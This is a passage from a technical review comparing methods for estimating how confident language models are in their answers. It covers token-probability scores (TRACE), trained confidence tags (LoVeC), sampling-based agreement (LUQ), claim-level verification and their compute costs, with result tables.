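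Xu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, use such local peaks. While the model writes, their program records two values for each token. The surprisal is −log of the probability of the chosen token, and the entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all possible tokens. The program combines them into a risk score:

R = α × D + β × M + γ × L

D is an entropy measure that weights tokens by their position, M is the highest average entropy in any short window, and L is the total surprisal adjusted for length. The weights α, β and γ add up to 1. The confidence is exp(−R), which can be computed without labels but isn't yet a probability. A second version, TRACE+, feeds a larger set of such features into a logistic regression fitted on labeled answers.

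The results below are averages over four sets of questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the Brier scores come after calibration on labeled answers.

| Method | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer (strongest baseline) | 0.149 | 0.758 |
| TRACE | 0.154 | 0.772 |
| TRACE+ | 0.137 | 0.792 |
| TRACE+ without answer length | 0.151 | 0.757 |

Rescaling alone lowered TRACE's Brier score from 0.182 to 0.154 and left its AUROC at 0.772, which supports the argument about LUQ. Across seven other models, TRACE+ reached a Brier score of 0.120 and an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.136 and 0.764 for the best baselines.

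Without answer length as a feature, TRACE+ was no better than the strongest baseline in the main test, though it remained ahead across the seven models (last row of the table). This is a reason for caution, because a long answer to a trivia question may be a sign of error, but the length of a sentence in a biography is probably weak evidence of whether it is true. Xu and colleagues score whole answers, so their results don't show how well TRACE would work for each sentence of a paragraph.

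TRACE+ was also weak at detecting errors in factual claims, with an AUROC of 0.607, compared with 0.927 for arithmetic errors. Its calibration depended on labels from the same kind of question. When the regression was fitted only on the other three datasets, the Brier score on MLQA, a multilingual question set, doubled from 0.173 to 0.347, while AUROC stayed at about 0.81.

No published test compares TRACE directly with a trained tag. On TriviaQA, TRACE+ had an AUROC of 0.847 with Qwen2.5-7B. With Llama-3-8B, Rewarding Doubt reached 0.859 and LoVeC's DPO model reached 0.712. The models and grading differ, but these results suggest that token probabilities are competitive with trained tags for short answers.

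Token probabilities can also be much better than an untrained confidence tag at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.554 for the stated confidence of Gemma 3 4B and 0.701 for its token entropy from a single pass. The model gave the top confidence value to 97.7% of its answers.

A developer with access to token probabilities should therefore test them before training a model to write confidence tags. But tags stay with the text, and once the model is trained, they don't require access to token probabilities.

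### Running cost

Zhang and colleagues timed LoVeC and LUQ on the 792 WildHallu test prompts, using Gemma-2-9B-It on a single A100 graphics processor. LoVeC was about 20 times faster in free-form tagging.

A count of the tokens explains part of this difference. Assume that an answer has six sentences and 180 tokens, that each tag takes 7 tokens including its markers, and that LUQ's ten further answers are as long as the first:

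| | Tokens generated | Agreement checks |
|---|---|---|
| Answer without confidence | 180 | 0 |
| LoVeC | 180 + 6 × 7 = 222 | 0 |
| LUQ | 11 × 180 = 1,980 | 6 × 10 = 60 |

LoVeC generates 23% more tokens than a plain answer and LUQ generates eleven times as many, so LUQ generates about 9 times as many tokens as LoVeC. The rest of the 20-fold difference in time must come from the agreement checks and the way the software ran them. The original LUQ also compares each additional answer with all the others to get one uncertainty value for the request, which would take 660 checks instead of 60. If the timed program did this, the checks could account for much of the time.

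The speed-up measures total computing work. With enough hardware, a developer can generate the ten extra answers at the same time as the first, so the user might wait only a little longer, but the total work would stay the same.

Costs rise quickly for methods that work claim by claim. If the six sentences contain 18 claims, semantic entropy with five answers per claim needs 90 short answers, in addition to the queries that extract the claims and write the questions. TRACE adds only a small calculation. (CoCA, which puts its confidence first, can even save part of the answer if the program stops early.)

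A developer has to weigh these savings against the compute and money spent on training. LoVeC's experiments took about 1,500 GPU hours for the whole project, which covered two model families and several training methods, so training one model would take less. This figure doesn't include the cost of grading with GPT-4o.

LoVeC generates 1,758 fewer tokens per answer than LUQ. If one GPU generates 1,000 tokens per second across all requests, this saves about 1.8 seconds of GPU time per answer, not counting the agreement checks. Recovering 1,500 GPU hours would then take about 3 million answers. If training a single model took 100 hours, recovering that time would take about 200,000 answers. A busy service would produce that many quickly, but someone checking a few thousand answers would do better with sampling or token probabilities. The developer also has to repeat the training when replacing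 the model.

### Combining stated confidence with sampling

Combining a tag with an agreement score can offset errors in either one. Zhang and colleagues averaged LUQ's score for each sentence with the tag from LoVeC's DPO model. The table lists the Brier score, ECE-M and Spearman correlation, in that order, as percentages.

| Model | Dataset | LoVeC, DPO | Average of DPO and LUQ |
|---|---|---|---|
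| Llama-3-8B | WildHallu | 6.3 / 5.4 / 62.1 | 11.9 / 7.2 / 64.3 |
| | Bios | 9.2 / 6.1 / 67.4 | 11.1 / 18.0 / 72.5 |
| | PopQA | 10.3 / 4.0 / 62.6 | 9.4 / 10.7 / 70.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | WildHallu | 4.1 / 1.3 / 51.8 | 7.3 / 5.1 / 56.1 |
| | Bios | 7.5 / 7.3 / 75.2 | 6.4 / 6.9 / 78.7 |
| | PopQA | 11.6 / 13.2 / 65.3 | 8.3 / 3.3 / 71.2 |

The Spearman correlation rose in all six cases, by about 5 points on average. The Brier score got worse in three of them and ECE-M in four, because averaging a well-calibrated tag with a raw LUQ score moves the result away from the right scale. For example, if a sentence is 90% likely to be true and has a tag of 0.9 and a LUQ score of 0.5, the average is 0.7. Rescaling LUQ first should keep most of the improvement in ranking without making the Brier score and ECE-M worse.

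The combined Brier score of 11.9 in the first row is an error. Averaging two scores also averages their errors, and the square of that average can't exceed the average of the two squared errors. LUQ has a Brier score of 14.5 and the tag has 6.3, so the combined score should be at most 10.4. The 11.9 may be a misprint, or the two scores may come from different sentences. The Llama figures for DPO also repeat the free-form results, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as a test on fixed text. The improvement in ranking appears with both models and is more believable.

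Ten further answers may be more than a combined method needs. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open models that reason at length before answering. The models stated their confidence with each answer but had no special training for it. The combined score is:

0.5 × share of samples with the most common answer + 0.5 × average confidence stated with that answer

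Suppose the model answers twice and states a confidence of 0.85 both times. The score is 0.925 if the answers agree and 0.675 if they differ. The table gives the AUROC over 17 tasks in three fields.

| Method | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
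| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Both | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers over two samples worked better than using either signal over eight. The gain over a single stated confidence was 12.9 points in mathematics and 6.4 points in the other fields. The signals catch different errors because disagreement means at least one answer is wrong, while stated confidence helps separate right answers from wrong ones when the samples agree.

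The tasks were mostly multiple-choice, and Del and colleagues measured only AUROC, so the scores may still be badly calibrated. The same idea would be easy to try with LoVeC. Generating two tagged answers takes about 444 tokens under the earlier assumptions, less than a quarter of LUQ's total.

A developer could also sample repeatedly only during training, using agreement among the answers as the target for the confidence tag. This can fail if the targets vary too little. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, nearly all the training targets were high, so the model did best by writing 95% for every question. CalibSFT, the training method based on 50 attempts per question, avoids this by balancing the targets.

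### Checking claims one by one

Outside verification looks for evidence that a claim is true, instead of measuring how sure the model is. Abbasli, Wang and Toyoda (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, describe a pipeline that could do this:

1. The model answers the question. It can also produce further sampled answers.
2. GPT-4o-mini splits the answer into claims of at most 15 words, each understandable without the rest of the text.
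3. A verifier scores each claim. It can be a language model, a system that retrieves documents, or a web search.
4. The program combines this score with the share of sampled answers that contain the claim: confidence = α × share + (1 − α) × verifier's score.
5. The program rescales the result on labeled data.

However, the published experiments didn't test outside evidence. The verifier's score came from the models' own stated confidence or token probabilities, so the results show the effect of extracting and rescaling claims, but not how much a search would add.

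The table compares this pipeline for GPT-4o with two other methods, temperature scaling and cross-examination. Temperature scaling rescales the probability of the whole answer. In cross-examination, one language model questions another to find contradictions. TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions about common misconceptions.

| Method | TriviaQA: ECE | Brier score | AUROC | TruthfulQA: ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
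|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.096 | 0.165 | 0.765 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.408 |
| Cross-examination | 0.171 | 0.194 | 0.747 | 0.112 | 0.079 | 0.411 |
| Claim-level pipeline | 0.006 | 0.208 | 0.623 | 0.412 | 0.330 | 0.370 |

The ECE of 0.006 on TriviaQA looks excellent, but the pipeline had the worst Brier score and AUROC of the three methods.

On TruthfulQA, the ECE rose to 0.412. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to consensus failure, in which GPT-4o confidently repeats a misconception, but their other figures don't fit this explanation. The error rate, averaged as a program accepts more and more answers starting with the most confident, was only 0.002, although AUROC was below 0.5. That combination is possible only if the marking accepted nearly every answer as correct. The high ECE would then mean that GPT-4o had too little confidence in answers marked correct,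 so this result is poor evidence for consensus failure, although the problem is real.

Abbasli and colleagues estimate that their method needs about six queries per question: one for the answer, one to extract the claims and one for each of about four claims. A paragraph with 18 claims would need 20. These counts exclude the extra sampled answers, even though the TriviaQA result for GPT-4o used α = 1 and so depended entirely on them. Extracting the claims also introduces errors, which affected roughly 8% to 12% of claims in a manual check of 50 examples.

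### Facts that the model has wrong every time

Outside evidence matters most when the model has learned something false. Suppose the training text gave the wrong birth year for a composer, and the model repeats it in all ten samples. Self-consistency is then 1, semantic entropy is 0 and the year's tokens have high probability. More sampling can't reveal the mistake because the samples all agree. Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit for LUQ.

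Such errors could be common in small models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Gemma 3 4B answered 36.5% of 2,000 questions wrongly in all ten attempts. The share of consistent errors is lower, since the wrong answers to a question may differ.

A trained tag can help a little here. Training on fact-checked labels can teach a model that its claims about obscure people are often wrong, even when it always makes the same claim. Take 100 such claims, of which 70 are true, and suppose the model can't tell which ones. An outside source covers 80 of them and is always right:

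| Method | Confidence | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement over ten samples | 1.0 for every claim | 0.30 |
| Calibrated tag | 0.7 for every claim | 0.21 |
| Outside source, with the tag for the other 20 claims | 1 or 0 where the source covers the claim, otherwise 0.7 | 0.042 |

The tag corrects the overall level of confidence, but only the source separates true claims from false ones. Evidence can also cover events after the model's training, although searches and fact-checkers make mistakes.

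### Using tags to decide what to check

Checking every claim is slow, so it makes sense to use the tags to choose. Suppose a model writes 1,000 statements with calibrated tags:

| Tag | Statements | False |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 500 | 50 |
| 6 | 300 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 140 |

Checking the 500 statements tagged 3 or 6 finds 260 of the 310 false ones, or 84%, assuming the checks are always right. Checking 500 statements at random would find about 155. If the product can leave statements out, it can drop those tagged 3 without checking them, which saves 200 searches but loses 60 true statements.

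When the number of checks is fixed in advance, only the order of the scores matters. LUQ and LoVeC's GRPO model would then be about equally good for choosing which statements to check, and LoVeC would be preferable because it takes less compute to run. Calibration matters when the program has to decide how many statements to check, or whether a check is worth doing.

This approach leaves 50 false statements among those tagged 9, including any that the model repeats with full confidence. The program should also check a random sample of the statements it would otherwise accept. In a sample of 50 statements tagged 9, about five should be false. If 15 are false, the tags are too high for this kind of question, and the developer should rescale them before using them to decide which checks to skip.
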